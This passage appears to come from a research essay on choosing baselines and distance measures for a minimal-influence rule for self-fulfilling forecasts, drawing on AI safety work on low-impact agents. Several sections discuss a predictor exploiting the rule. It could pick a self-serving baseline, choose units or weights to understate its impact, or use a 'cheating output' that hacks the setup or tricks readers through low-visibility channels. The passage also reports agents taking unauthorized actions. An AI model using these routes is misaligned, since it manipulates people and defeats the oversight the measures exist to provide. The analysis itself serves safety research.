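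But *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly looked for side effects in language-model agents when evaluating a finished agent, not while training it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) checks finished agents without a baseline state. It gave 11 leading models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and counted actions the user had not authorized. Such actions occurred in 15.2 percent of the 2,211 runs, and in 38.8 percent of the runs with ambiguous instructions. User authorization works as a standard for emails because the user's request settles which messages the agent may send. A newspaper's readers give it no comparable list of permitted effects on their behavior, so measuring its influence on them requires a baseline.

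### Interference and offsetting by forecast

A forecaster that measured influence from the starting state would interfere just as the sushi agents did. Suppose a small party had a 10 percent chance of winning a seat when the forecaster started work in January. The party then campaigned well, and by June it would have an 80 percent chance if nobody published a forecast. Supporters stay at home if they believe the party will lose, so forecasts of 10, 50 and 85 percent would each be accurate if published. If influence is measured from January, the 10 percent forecast has none, so the rule selects it, and publishing it undoes a change that the party and its voters brought about. The rule selects the 85 percent forecast if influence is measured from what would happen in June without a forecast, because the difference is then only 5 points.

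Offsetting can occur when a forecaster publishes repeatedly. Suppose the bank from the earlier examples would face a 55 percent chance of a run if no newspaper had ever published a forecast about it. The newspaper announced 10 percent, which calmed the customers, and adopted the minimal-influence rule the next month. If the baseline is inaction from the start, the rule selects 60 percent, the accurate forecast closest to 55, and brings back the panic that the earlier forecast had ended. Under stepwise inaction, the comparison is with the newspaper withholding only this month's forecast. The customers would still be calm, with perhaps a 12 percent chance of a run, so the rule selects 10 percent.

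The stepwise baseline looks better here, but it also preserves harmful effects. Suppose instead that the chance of a run without a forecast was 30 percent, and that the newspaper announced 90 percent by mistake. If it publishes nothing the next month, the customers remain alarmed and the chance of a run is 88 percent, which becomes the stepwise baseline. The rule then selects 90 percent again, with a measured influence of 2 points. If the baseline is inaction from the start, it stays at 30 percent and the rule selects 10 percent, which repairs the mistake.

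Krakovna found the same difficulty with agents, in a 2020 post that Flo summarized for the Alignment Newsletter. In one of her examples, a car has to accelerate to reach its destination and will then run a red light and hit a pedestrian unless it brakes. Once the car is moving, the collision happens by default, so the stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to stop. Extending the comparison into the future does not help, because it penalizes the agent for the collision when the car accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. A baseline of inaction from the start does encourage braking, because no collision happens if the car never moves.

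So some offsetting is desirable. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) suggest that an agent should undo changes that were only a means to finishing its task, such as opening a door on the way to the shops, but leave alone the consequences that made the task worth doing, such as the rescued vase. They conclude that no existing baseline makes this distinction.

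The distinction is harder still to apply to a forecast. If the newspaper's task is only to be accurate, both the calm and the panic are by-products, and it should undo both. But if people read forecasts to act on them, as Heitzig argues, their reactions are the reason for publishing. Someone would have to judge whether a particular reaction was a benefit or a mistake, because that can't be determined from the distance from a baseline.

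The accuracy requirement limits the harm a poor baseline can do. A penalized agent can take any action that brings the world closer to the baseline, including putting a vase back on a conveyor belt. The minimal-influence rule can only choose among self-consistent forecasts, which are those that would come true if issued. If there is only one, the rule selects it whatever the baseline is, so a poor baseline can cause interference or offsetting only when there are several.

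### What would happen without the forecast?

The agents' baselines differ mainly in when inaction begins. A forecaster also has to decide what counts as inaction, because people who expected a forecast can interpret its absence in several ways.

In the simplest baseline, **no publication**, the predictor makes a forecast and nobody sees it. This works well if nobody was expecting a forecast. But Rubi and Johannes point out that people who want an answer are likely to ask again, perhaps in different words, and that the predictor's answers to related questions can reveal the withheld forecast. If the newspaper withholds its forecast of a run but publishes a forecast of the bank's share price, customers can work out much of what it withheld. The withheld forecast then has an influence even in the baseline. To prevent this, the baseline would have to withhold the answers to all closely related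 questions too.

**Visible refusal.** Readers who expect a forecast notice when it is missing. Suppose the bank is in trouble one week in ten, and the newspaper has a guardrail that blocks its forecast in 80 percent of the troubled weeks and 5 percent of the others. A blank space then appears in 12.5 percent of weeks, and the bank is in trouble in 64 percent of those. Readers who know how the guardrail works will take the blank space as a warning. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) describes the same effect in software agents. A file search that finds nothing gives the agent no text to use, but it may lead the agent to infer that the file is elsewhere and abandon the correct folder.

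Heitzig uses refusal as the baseline in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*. In his main example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. Forecasts of 10, 80 and 90 percent would each be accurate, and a refusal would leave the chance at 40 percent. The minimal-influence rule would therefore select 10 percent, the closest to 40. The startup's chance of success thus depends on how the founder and her investors would react to a refusal. If they took it slightly better, leaving the chance at 46 percent, the rule would select 80 percent.

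**A simpler predictor's forecast.** Rubi and Johannes also consider replacing the predictor with a simple one that gives a fixed set of probabilities. People still receive a forecast, so they don't infer anything from a missing one or look for another source. The baseline is then the outcome that follows the simple forecast. If the bank's customers receive a fixed forecast of a 20 percent chance of a run, and trust it as much as the usual forecast, the baseline is R(20%), or 15.8 percent.

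The stand-in's number still affects the result. For the bank, the rule selects 10 percent if that number is below about 40 percent, 60 percent if it is between about 40 and 73 percent, and 90 percent if it is higher. Rubi and Johannes warn that the stand-in is a risk if the predictor has any control over its design. A long-run average, fixed before the question arises, would be harder for the predictor to influence.

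Researchers have proposed similar baselines for agents. One commenter on Krakovna's post suggested training a less capable agent and using its behavior as the baseline instead of inaction. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cites a proposal by Vanessa Kosoy to use the performance of an agent that hands every decision to a human. For a newspaper, this would mean printing the forecast of an ordinary financial journalist.

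The most thorough baseline is a world in which the predictor does not exist. Lindner and colleagues note that this differs from a world in which the predictor exists but stays silent, because the presence of an AI system can itself change what people do. Rubi and Johannes object that people in a world without the predictor would want forecasts and would build another one. Ruling this out means imagining a world where nobody can build a predictor, which may differ so much from ours that we learn little from its outcomes. There is also no clear boundary around what to remove, because trading algorithms make predictions too, and people can create asset bubbles without any machine.

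Such a remote baseline would also be hard to estimate. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes asking an AI system what would happen if its output had no influence, for example because someone deleted it at once. But it cautions that if an imagined scenario contradicts the system's training data, the probabilities are undefined and any answer could look valid. A modern economy without forecasts is harder to reconcile with that data than the deletion of one answer.

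Doing nothing may also be dangerous. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a highway, where inaction probably means a crash. Krakovna and colleagues add that this agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would spill it anyway. A forecasting service can become equally hard to switch off. If a city's drivers have relied on traffic forecasts for years, a morning without one might bring gridlock. A forecast that causes a long traffic jam could then count as having little influence, because it would be compared with that gridlock.

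For a forecast that people have come to expect, a simple stand-in seems the best of these baselines. It avoids the alarm a blank page would cause and the disruption of suddenly publishing nothing, and the designers could publish it. For a one-off question that nobody expects an answer to, publishing nothing is simpler and doesn't require anyone to pick a number.

The designers should fix the baseline in advance, whichever one they choose. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which concerns insurance for the actions of AI agents, has the contract specify what counts as doing nothing in each situation. This prevents the agent's operator from seeing the price of an action and then choosing the default that makes the action's impact look smallest. A predictor that could choose its own baseline could understate its impact in the same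 way.

### Several predictors at once

Suppose two newspapers both announce a 90 percent chance of a bank run, and the chance would have been 30 percent without any forecasts. If either paper had published no forecast, customers would still have read the other's, and the chance would still have been 90 percent. Each paper's influence, measured separately, is therefore zero, although together they raised the chance by 60 points. Each would also have zero influence if both announced 10 percent or both announced 60 percent. Once the papers agree on an accurate forecast, measuring their influence separately gives neither a reason to change it.

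Counterfactual predictors have a related problem, which Rubi and Johannes illustrate with two AI companies that each ask their own system about semiconductor prices. Each system assumes that nobody will read its own answer but accounts for people reading the other's. Each therefore revises its forecast in response to the other, and they can settle only at a fixed point. Designing each system to assume that it does not exist only shortens this process. With n such systems, each predicts a world containing the other n − 1, so the final answer comes from n rounds of prediction.

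This can change what the minimal-influence rule selects. Suppose the bank would face a 70 percent chance of a run if no newspaper published anything. A newspaper with no competitors then has a baseline of 70 percent, and the rule selects 60 percent. Suppose next that there are competitors, each of which forecasts what would happen if it did not exist itself, and that customers respond to a forecast in the same way however many papers print it. A single competitor would publish 70 percent, which would raise the chance of a run, and so the newspaper's baseline, to 71.8 percent. With two competitors, each would publish 71.8 percent, and the baseline would be 73.8 percent. With three, the baseline would be 75.9 percent, which is above the 75 percent threshold, so the rule would select 90 percent even though the bank and its customers have not changed.

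The remedy is to measure every paper's influence against a world where they all withhold their forecasts on the question. The baseline is then 70 percent again, however many competitors there are. But the papers, or a regulator, would have to agree on which forecasts to include, and someone would have to estimate what would happen without any of them. If forecasts are common, making that estimate comes close to imagining a world without predictors, though only for one question.

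### A reference point the asker cannot reach

Heitzig objects that an unread answer describes the wrong world, which might seem to rule it out even as a baseline. The founder knew when she asked that she would read the answer, so she was never in a world where it goes unread.

Krakovna's work on agents suggests a reply. When a commenter on her post asked whether an impact measure should first judge how good the baseline is, since the default outcome may be terrible, she answered that the baseline represents what happens by default, not what should happen. It is used to filter out changes that the agent did not cause. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* similarly distinguishes a reference point for measuring impact from a standard for judging performance. Under the minimal-influence rule, nobody tells the founder that the baseline is true or desirable.

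The reply works because every measure of causal influence refers to something that did not happen. To find out what a medicine did for a patient who took it, a doctor has to consider what would have happened without it. Heitzig's own method also needs such a reference. His oracle reports a set of probabilities, and he proves that the set always includes the probability that would result if the oracle refused to answer.

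Part of the objection still holds. A reference point can be useful without being true, but it has to be relevant to the person asking. The founder could actually be refused a forecast, so the chance of success after a refusal describes a real alternative for her. In a world where she never thought of asking, she may be a different person, perhaps with fewer doubts about her company. Comparing that world with the one where she gets a forecast would then include the effects of her doubts as well as those of the forecast. To isolate the effect of the forecast, the baseline has to keep the question and change only the answer. A stand-in forecast does this, and so does a refusal, although people draw inferences from a refusal.

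### What does not carry over

An agent's penalty competes with its task. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, reaching the goal ended the episode and earned a reward of 1, but it also removed every opportunity to pursue the auxiliary goals. The scaled penalty was therefore 1, and the net reward was 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never went to the goal. *RLVP* (2026) trains agents with penalties that a program can check. Agents trained on the penalty alone, with no reward for the outcome, did not complete the task in any run, a failure the paper calls the inaction trap.

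Lindner and colleagues expect the same problem wherever small actions have large and unpredictable consequences. Every action then leads far from the baseline, so a high penalty weight stops the agent from acting at all, while a low one allows real damage along with harmless changes to things like the weather.

The minimal-influence rule avoids this trap because it uses influence only to rank forecasts that are already accurate, so the forecaster still publishes an accurate forecast in an unpredictable environment. The rule has no weight to set, and it needs nothing like AUP's Scale(s) because doubling or squaring every distance D leaves the order of the forecasts unchanged.

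A large enough side-effect penalty can make an agent leave a task undone, but the rule only ranks accurate forecasts and cannot reject them all. It selects the least influential one even if that forecast changes the outcome by 80 points. Only a separate check, such as Bengio and colleagues' guardrail, can stop its publication.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks its values in strict order, which is closer to the minimal-influence rule than a weighted penalty is. Truthfulness ranks above low impact, so the agent may not lie to reduce its effect on the world. Low impact ranks above the task reward, so the agent gives up some of its task when the side effects are too large. A forecaster's task is to tell the truth, so it has no lower-ranked task to give up for the sake of low impact.

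## Which distance should measure the influence?

After fixing a baseline, the designers still have to choose the distance D. This choice can change which forecast the rule selects, even for a single yes-or-no event. For the bank with a 30 percent baseline, the rule selects the forecast of 10 percent over 60 percent if D is the difference in percentage points. If D is the difference in log-odds, the rule selects 60 percent, because going from 30 to 10 percent divides the odds of a run by 3.9, while going from 30 to 60 percent multiplies them by only 3.5.

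Forecasts of quantities such as prices leave more room for disagreement, because a distribution can change in its center, spread or extremes. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) reviews ten ways to measure the distance between two distributions. One reason it gives for preferring a particular distance is that the distance's interpretation fits the problem.

### What the common distances notice

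Let q(x) be the probability of outcome x after publication, and b(x) its probability in the baseline. (For a continuous quantity, q and b are densities, and integrals replace the sums below.)

**Difference of means.** This compares only the averages:

|mean of q − mean of b|

Suppose a share price would stay at 100 without a forecast, and a forecast sends it to 50 or 150 with equal probability. The mean is still 100, so comparing the means gives an influence of zero.

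**Total variation.** This adds up the changes in probability across all outcomes and halves the total:

½ Σ |q(x) − b(x)|

Total variation distance is the largest change that publishing the forecast makes to the probability of any event, so it lies between 0 and 1. It reflects changes in spread, but not how far outcomes move. Suppose inflation would be exactly 2 percent without a forecast. A forecast that raises it to 3 percent and one that raises it to 30 percent both score 1, because each reduces the probability of 2 percent inflation from 1 to 0.

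**Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence.** This is the average logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's two probabilities. It has two directions, because one can average over what happens after publication or over what would happen in the baseline:

KL(q‖b) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/b(x))

KL(b‖q) = Σ b(x) log(b(x)/q(x))

KL(q‖b) measures how quickly an observer could tell from the outcomes that someone had published the forecast. For the bank's 10 percent forecast and 30 percent baseline, it is 0.116, so the observer would need the outcomes of about 20 such banks before the evidence typically favored publication over no publication by ten to one.

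KL divergence gives more weight to rare events than total variation does. Raising a probability from one in a million to one in a thousand gives a total variation of about 0.001, the same as raising it from 50 to 50.1 percent. But KL(q‖b), where q is the distribution after publication and b is the baseline, is about 3,000 times as large for the rare event. KL(q‖b) is infinite if publication makes possible an outcome that the baseline rules out, and KL(b‖q) is infinite if publication rules out an outcome that the baseline allows. Neither direction depends on how far apart the outcomes are. If publication moves inflation from one certain value to another, both are infinite whether the new value is 3 percent or 30 percent.

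**Wasserstein distance.** If each distribution were a heap of sand, this would be the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where work is the amount of sand times the distance it travels. For a single quantity, the formula is

∫ |F_q(x) − F_b(x)| dx

where F_q(x) and F_b(x) are the probabilities of an outcome of x or less. The two inflation forecasts now score 1 and 28. Wasserstein distance also registers rare events in proportion to how far away they are. In an example from Gibbs and Su, the baseline outcome is certain to be 0, and the other distribution has a one-in-n chance of an outcome of n. With n = 1,000, the total variation is only 0.001, but the Wasserstein distance is 1. A certain shift from 0 to 1 would also score 1, so this distance does not separate a small, sure change from a remote chance of a huge one.

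Most of these differences don't show up in the bank example. For a yes-or-no event coded as 1 or 0, the difference of means, total variation and Wasserstein distance all equal the change in probability, so with these three the rule still switches from 10 to 60 percent at a baseline of 35 percent. It switches at 33.3 percent under KL(q‖b), 31.2 percent under KL(b‖q) and 29.0 percent under log-odds.

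### Each forecast wins under some distance

Armstrong's toy model shows how much further the distances can diverge when the outcome is a number. Its baseline outcome has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A forecast of −2 changes only the mean, a forecast of 4 raises both to 4, and the cheating output makes the outcome exactly 2.5.

| Distance from baseline | Forecast −2 | Forecast 4 | Cheating output 2.5 | Selected |
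|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Total variation | 0.87 | 0.67 | 1 | 4 |
| KL(q‖b) | 4.5 | 10.6 | infinite | −2 |
| KL(b‖q) | 4.5 | 1.2 | infinite | 4 |
| Wasserstein | 3.00 | 3.50 | 1.56 | 2.5 |

Each of the three outputs is selected under at least one distance, so the forecast depends on the choice of D. The distances still disagree when the cheating output is excluded. The difference of means is the same for −2 and 4, Wasserstein distance and KL(q‖b) select −2, and total variation and KL(b‖q) select 4.

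These disagreements come from the wide spread of outcomes after a forecast of 4. The wide distribution shares 33 percent of its probability with the baseline, compared with 13 percent for the narrow distribution around −2, so its total variation distance is smaller. KL(b‖q) is also relatively small, because the outcomes that are likely in the baseline, near 1, are less than one standard deviation from 4. But the wide distribution also makes an outcome of 8 plausible. In the baseline, 8 is seven standard deviations above the mean and practically impossible, so KL(q‖b) is large. Wasserstein distance includes both the shift of 3 in the mean and the extra distance that probability must move to reach the new extremes.

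A designer who worries about extreme outcomes has reason to prefer KL(q‖b), while one who mainly wants familiar outcomes to remain likely might choose KL(b‖q). We can't determine mathematically which concern is the right one.

Total variation and KL divergence reject the cheating output only because the cheating removes all the noise from the outcome. If it left the outcome with its usual standard deviation of 1, the scores would be 0.55 for total variation, 1.1 for KL divergence in either direction and 1.5 for Wasserstein distance. Every distance in the table would then select the cheating output, because they all depend only on the distribution of outcomes, not on how the predictor caused them.

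### Distances as guarantees

Total variation and Wasserstein distance also limit how much publication can matter to people. Gibbs and Su express both as the largest possible change in an expected value. If a person rates every outcome between 0 and 1, publication can change their expected rating by at most the total variation distance. If the ratings instead change by at most 1 for each unit the outcome moves, the limit is the Wasserstein distance.

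The theory of performative prediction relies on this second guarantee. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, give the standard definition of sensitivity. A response is ε-sensitive if changing a model's parameters by one unit moves the resulting data distribution by a Wasserstein distance of at most ε. For a single published probability, this becomes

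W(R(p), R(p′)) ≤ ε |p − p′|

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use this limit to prove that retraining converges. Each round of retraining produces the model with the lowest average loss on the latest data, where the average gradient of the loss (its slope as the model's parameters change) is zero. If moving a data point by one unit changes the gradient by at most β, then a shift in the distribution changes the average gradient by at most β times the Wasserstein distance. If ε is small enough and the loss rises steeply enough around its minimum, the minimum moves less with each round.

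For the bank, ε is 1.245, the steepest slope of the response map. Suppose the baseline is the outcome after a stand-in forecast of 20 percent, which gives a 15.8 percent chance of a run. Publishing 90 percent instead can move that chance by at most 1.245 × 70, or about 87 percentage points, and actually moves it by 74. Publishing 10 percent can move it by at most about 12 points and actually moves it by 6.

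A forecaster who knew only ε could use such limits to rule out a large influence. But the limit depends only on how far a forecast is from the stand-in, so the forecaster couldn't use it to tell which of two equally distant forecasts has less influence, or to bound the effect of publishing no forecast. Some responses also have no finite ε. In Armstrong's model, the noise jumps from 0 to 1 just above a forecast of −2.5, so a tiny change in the forecast there moves the outcome distribution by about 0.8.

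KL divergence has a different role in a method by Xue and Sun, which Kehrenberg and colleagues describe. The method is for predictors that have only an estimate of how people will respond. It considers every response within a fixed KL divergence of the estimate and prepares for the worst one. This guards against misjudged probabilities, but not against outcomes the estimate rules out, because any response that includes them has infinite divergence and is never considered.

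### Which facts about the world should count?

So far, D has compared only the distributions of the quantity being forecast. A share price forecast can also lead to a factory closing, so the designers may want D to cover more of the world, but it cannot cover everything. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, call this the fundamental challenge for any measure of impact, because everything an AI system does or doesn't do rearranges particles, and the differences grow over time.

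A complete description of the world would also include the forecast itself. The text of a published forecast appears in no world where the newspaper printed nothing, so the worlds with the forecast and the worlds without it do not overlap. Total variation is then 1 for every forecast and KL divergence is infinite, so the minimal-influence rule cannot choose among accurate forecasts. Armstrong and Levinstein rejected KL divergence for this reason when comparing worlds where an AI system is on with worlds where it is off. They suggested that some bounded divergence might work, but did not choose one.

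In another design, Armstrong and Levinstein leave the AI system's message out of the comparison and penalize only the AI's other effects. To make the comparison possible, a backup system sends a random message whenever the AI is off, so every message has some chance of appearing whether the AI is on or off. This blocks hidden routes of influence, such as an AI escaping from its computer, but they note that it doesn't make the message safe. The design would be of little use here because a forecaster influences people through its message.

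### Unpredictable effects

Weather is chaotic, so tiny disturbances eventually change it completely. Printing a newspaper changes next month's storms, but nobody can say how. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that such effects should not count. In their example, an AI system makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice as a result, and Alice wins. The effect is large, but many other trivial events could have swung the election.

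D doesn't count such effects if it compares probability distributions, but it does if it compares individual worlds and then averages the differences. Suppose a storm will hit one of ten towns with equal probability, and printing a forecast about a bank unpredictably changes which town it hits. Each town has a 10 percent chance of being hit with or without the forecast, so the distance between the two distributions is zero. But the storm has a 90 percent chance of hitting a different town if the forecast is printed than if it isn't, so the average difference between worlds is greater than zero. The distances defined above all compare distributions, so they don't count such effects.

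It is easy to make the mistake of measuring distance before averaging. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, agree that a measure should count only predictable impact, but one of their formulas takes the largest difference between the features of the actual world and those of a randomly drawn baseline world, and then averages it. In a noisy world, that average is positive even for a forecast that nobody reads.

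Comparing distributions does not fully remove the problem, because what counts as predictable depends on the predictor. A better predictor might foresee that printing the forecast will send the storm to one town and withholding it will send the storm to another. Total variation then rises from 0 to 1, although neither the forecast nor its physical effects have changed. Arbital's *Low impact*, an article in an online AI alignment encyclopedia, describes the same risk for agents. If an AI system comes to understand that each of its actions affects every particle within reach, the penalty no longer distinguishes one action from another, and a system that behaved safely in training could later become dangerous.

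The same *low impact* article also warns that if any action will rearrange the atmosphere anyway, a penalty for moving atoms doesn't deter a system from choosing how they are arranged. This is an argument for counting the effects that a predictor foresees, even when they pass through a chaotic process. Otherwise, a predictor that could steer a storm with the wording of a forecast could do so without penalty.

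### Coarse descriptions

Armstrong and Levinstein's main proposal is to describe the world by a long list of varied facts, in a scheme they call twenty billion questions. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds that agree on every item belong to the same cell, whatever their atoms are doing. The penalty is the largest change in the probability of any cell:

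max over cells c of |P(c | AI on) − P(c | AI off)|

The AI system only has to estimate this penalty, so nobody needs to measure billions of variables. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that a system could not gain great power without disturbing at least some of them. The list must leave out anything tied too closely to the system's operation. For example, the AI's own electricity use would reveal at once that it was on, but a whole country's electricity use might not. Similarly, the list for a newspaper forecast would have to leave out its number of readers.

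Taking the maximum over cells can miss a large influence that is spread across many of them. Twenty yes-or-no facts give about a million cells. Suppose these cells are equally likely in the baseline, and a forecast makes one of the facts certain. Half the cells double in probability and the other half become impossible, but no single cell changes by more than about one in a million. Total variation, which is half the sum of these changes, is 0.5. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for softer versions of the maximum, and with so many cells the penalty needs one that adds changes together.

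Coarse descriptions also let changes cancel out. An agent that is penalized whenever the listed variables leave their baseline path has a reason to push them back, and doing this across the whole world could take enormous power. In an example from Arbital, an AI system cures cancer and then keeps the annual number of deaths constant by other means. Comparing predicted distributions reduces this problem for chaotic effects, because the agent has no need to cancel effects that nobody can foresee. It does not help with deaths, because a cure's effect on them is easy to predict.

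A forecaster that only chooses among accurate forecasts cannot take such action, but it could still favor a forecast whose effects cancel. Suppose two forecasts about the uptake of a new cancer drug would both be accurate, and either would prevent 1,000 cancer deaths compared with publishing nothing. One of them also makes people so confident in the drug that they skip screening, which causes 1,000 deaths. If D measures only total deaths, this forecast counts as having no influence, and the rule selects it. Counting the deaths prevented and the deaths caused separately would avoid this, but the designers would have to know in advance that the distinction mattered.

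Armstrong and Levinstein also consider measures that avoid choosing variables. One is how much evidence a later observer would need to tell whether the AI had ever been on. They give the example of a resident of 19th-century London who left no trace and so probably had very little impact. A published forecast scores badly on this measure even if nobody acted on it, because a copy in a library is evidence that it was made. Another measure compares the general shape of the two distributions, such as their variance and number of peaks. In Armstrong's model, the distribution after a forecast of −2 has the same shape as the baseline, so comparing shape alone would miss a shift of three standard deviations.

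### Weighting by what people care about

Naiff and Goel conclude that a measure of impact has to depend on what people care about, and cannot rely on a natural level of detail, such as tracking large objects and ignoring atoms. They illustrate this with the orbit imbalance problem, in which an AI system notices that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact were measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial compared with this shift.

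*World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* reaches a similar view from small cases. It lists events that we would miss if we defined impact as a change in the identity of objects. Being locked in a room or failing an important exam changes almost no objects but matters a great deal to the person concerned.

Attainable utility preservation, the penalty for agents described above, avoids this mistake by measuring abilities. But it measures the agent's own abilities, and a predictor that only publishes forecasts can do much the same things whichever forecast it publishes. A version for forecasts would have to measure what the readers can still do. After a bank run, for example, customers who have lost their savings can no longer buy a house. The designers would then have to decide whose abilities to include, and which of those people's goals to consider.

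Armstrong and Levinstein offer a more direct way to bring in values. They take a large set U of utility functions, each of which scores possible worlds, and use the largest change in any expected score. Leaving out a further step in which they vary the background information, the penalty is

max over u in U of |E(u | AI on) − E(u | AI off)|

They want U to contain roughly everything people may care about, and suggest that the AI or another advanced system could propose the list. They would also add other functions in case the list missed something, but exclude any that depend directly on whether the AI is on.

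In this formula, designers who want to stay neutral can add more utility functions to U, which makes the result depend less on any particular set of values. If U contains every function with scores between 0 and 1, the penalty equals total variation. On a detailed description of the world, total variation gives every forecast a score of 1, so the rule can't choose between them. Using a narrower U means deciding whose concerns to leave out.

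Weights raise the same issue. Suppose one accurate forecast of a share price moves the price by 3 percent and leads to 500 job losses, and another moves it by 5 percent and leads to none. If only the price counts, the rule selects the first. If every 100 jobs lost count as much as w percentage points of the price, the first forecast has an influence of 3 + 5w and the second has an influence of 5, so the rule selects the second when w exceeds 0.4. Probability theory doesn't determine whether 100 jobs should count for more than 0.4 percentage points of a share price.

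### The log-odds of a named harm

The guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* takes the use of values furthest, because it considers only the effect on one harmful event, H. As a formula, the influence of releasing a forecast q is

max(0, logit P(H | release q) − logit P(H | withhold q))

where logit p is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Because only increases count, this is not a distance in the usual sense. It also ignores every change that has no effect on H, including the movement of atoms and planets.

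Log-odds make the measure sensitive to rare disasters. Suppose H is a financial crisis. A forecast that raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.2 percent increases the log-odds by 0.69, while one that raises it from 50 to 50.1 percent increases them by only 0.004, although each would cause one additional crisis in a thousand cases. This emphasis on rare events makes sense if their probabilities are supposed to stay tiny, but it can give odd results when harms are common. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would block the rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent but allow a rise from 50 to 60 percent, which increases the log-odds by 0.41 and causes 100 times as many additional crises.

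Log-odds are infinite at probabilities of 0 and 1, so for the measure of total risk, Bengio and colleagues set limits close to those values and treat any probability beyond a limit as equal to it. The choice of limit matters for the most extreme disasters. If the lower limit were 0.1 percent, a rise in probability from one in a million to one in a thousand would not register.

Small increases can also add up. Suppose ten successive forecasts each raise the log-odds of a crisis by 0.4, compared with withholding that forecast, and the effects last. Each increase is below the threshold of 0.5, but together they raise the probability from 0.1 percent to about 5.2 percent. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit on the total risk from the series. They acknowledge that keeping each forecast within the threshold does not guarantee that the total stays within this limit.

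They leave the definition of H to people and call it a normative choice. They suggest that a definition that could withstand strong optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own. They consider an imperfect definition acceptable because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis, not the training of the predictor. If H were the distance in the minimal-influence rule, it would also help decide which forecast people receive. It would leave many ties, too. For example, if the bank had an 80 percent baseline, the forecasts of 10 and 60 percent would both score zero for the harm of a run.

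### Why the distance needs a judgment

A suitable distance has to be finite and give different scores to different forecasts, or the rule cannot be used to choose between them. It should be sensitive to changes in spread and to small chances of disaster, and exclude effects that the predictor could not foresee. It should also treat 30 percent inflation as further from 2 percent than 3 percent inflation is. To be free of value judgments as well, it could not depend on anyone's view of which outcomes are important or similar.

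Nobody has shown that a value-free distance can do all of this, and a simple example suggests why. Suppose a distance depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, as total variation and KL divergence do, so that swapping the names of two outcomes never changes it. Let the baseline be inflation of exactly 2 percent, and compare a forecast that leads to exactly 3 percent with one that leads to exactly 30 percent. Swapping the names "3 percent" and "30 percent" turns one case into the other without changing the baseline, so the distance must give both forecasts the same score. Any distance that gives them different scores has to use information about how far apart the outcomes are, which someone must supply.

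Wasserstein distance takes into account how far apart outcomes are. This requires choosing a scale, even for a single number, where the units seem to supply one. Suppose a share price would be 100 without a forecast, one accurate forecast would bring it to 60, and another would bring it to 150. In dollars, 60 is closer to the baseline. Measured by ratios, 150 is closer, because it multiplies the price by 1.5, while a fall to 60 divides it by 1.67. An investor who has borrowed money to buy the shares might consider the fall far worse than the rise, whichever scale is used. With several quantities, such as prices and jobs, the units provide no common scale.

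Heitzig's set of probabilities avoids the choice of distance. The procedure for finding it in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* uses neither the order of probabilities nor the distance between them, so exchanging an event with its opposite makes no difference. The minimal-influence rule has to give people one forecast, and Heitzig thinks a capable system could learn to exploit any rule for picking one. A predictor that could adjust the units, variables or weights could use them to get the forecast it preferred.

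## Can the rule favor manipulation that is hard to see?

A distance between outcome distributions measures how far a forecast moved the outcome, but whether the forecast was manipulative depends on how it influenced people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which gives people facts and reasons they can examine for themselves. Manipulation gets around their ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. By this definition, a forecast can manipulate its readers and still leave the outcome close to the baseline.

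In Armstrong's toy model, for example, the rule selects the cheating output at 2.5, which hacks the setup or tricks the reader, because its influence by Wasserstein distance is 1.56, about half that of either ordinary accurate forecast.

Armstrong could have put the trick anywhere in the range, but tricks have a general advantage under the rule. An ordinary forecast is accurate only at a fixed point of the response map, and in this model both ordinary fixed points move the mean by 3. A trick that makes its own forecast come true adds a fixed point wherever it works. If it worked at 1, the outcome would always be 1, and the Wasserstein distance would fall to 0.80. If it also kept the usual noise, the outcome would match the baseline exactly and every distance would be zero. The accuracy requirement would not exclude the trick, because its forecast is accurate.

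### Effects outside the measured quantity

The trick's effects on the reader, or on the computer it hacks, do not appear in the outcome, so they add nothing to the measured influence. A low-visibility channel is a route like this, where a forecast changes the world without much changing the quantities that the influence measure records.

Such channels do the most damage when measured and unmeasured effects trade off. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. If the reaction that produces the least waste is also the most toxic, the penalty pushes the system toward it. Changing the weight of the penalty does not help, since a high weight shuts the plant and a low one still allows the toxic reaction. The rule limits both kinds of effect if forecasts that move the measured quantity a lot also tend to move everything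 else a lot, but if forecasts involve the same trade-off as the chemical reactions, it reduces measured effects by increasing unmeasured ones.

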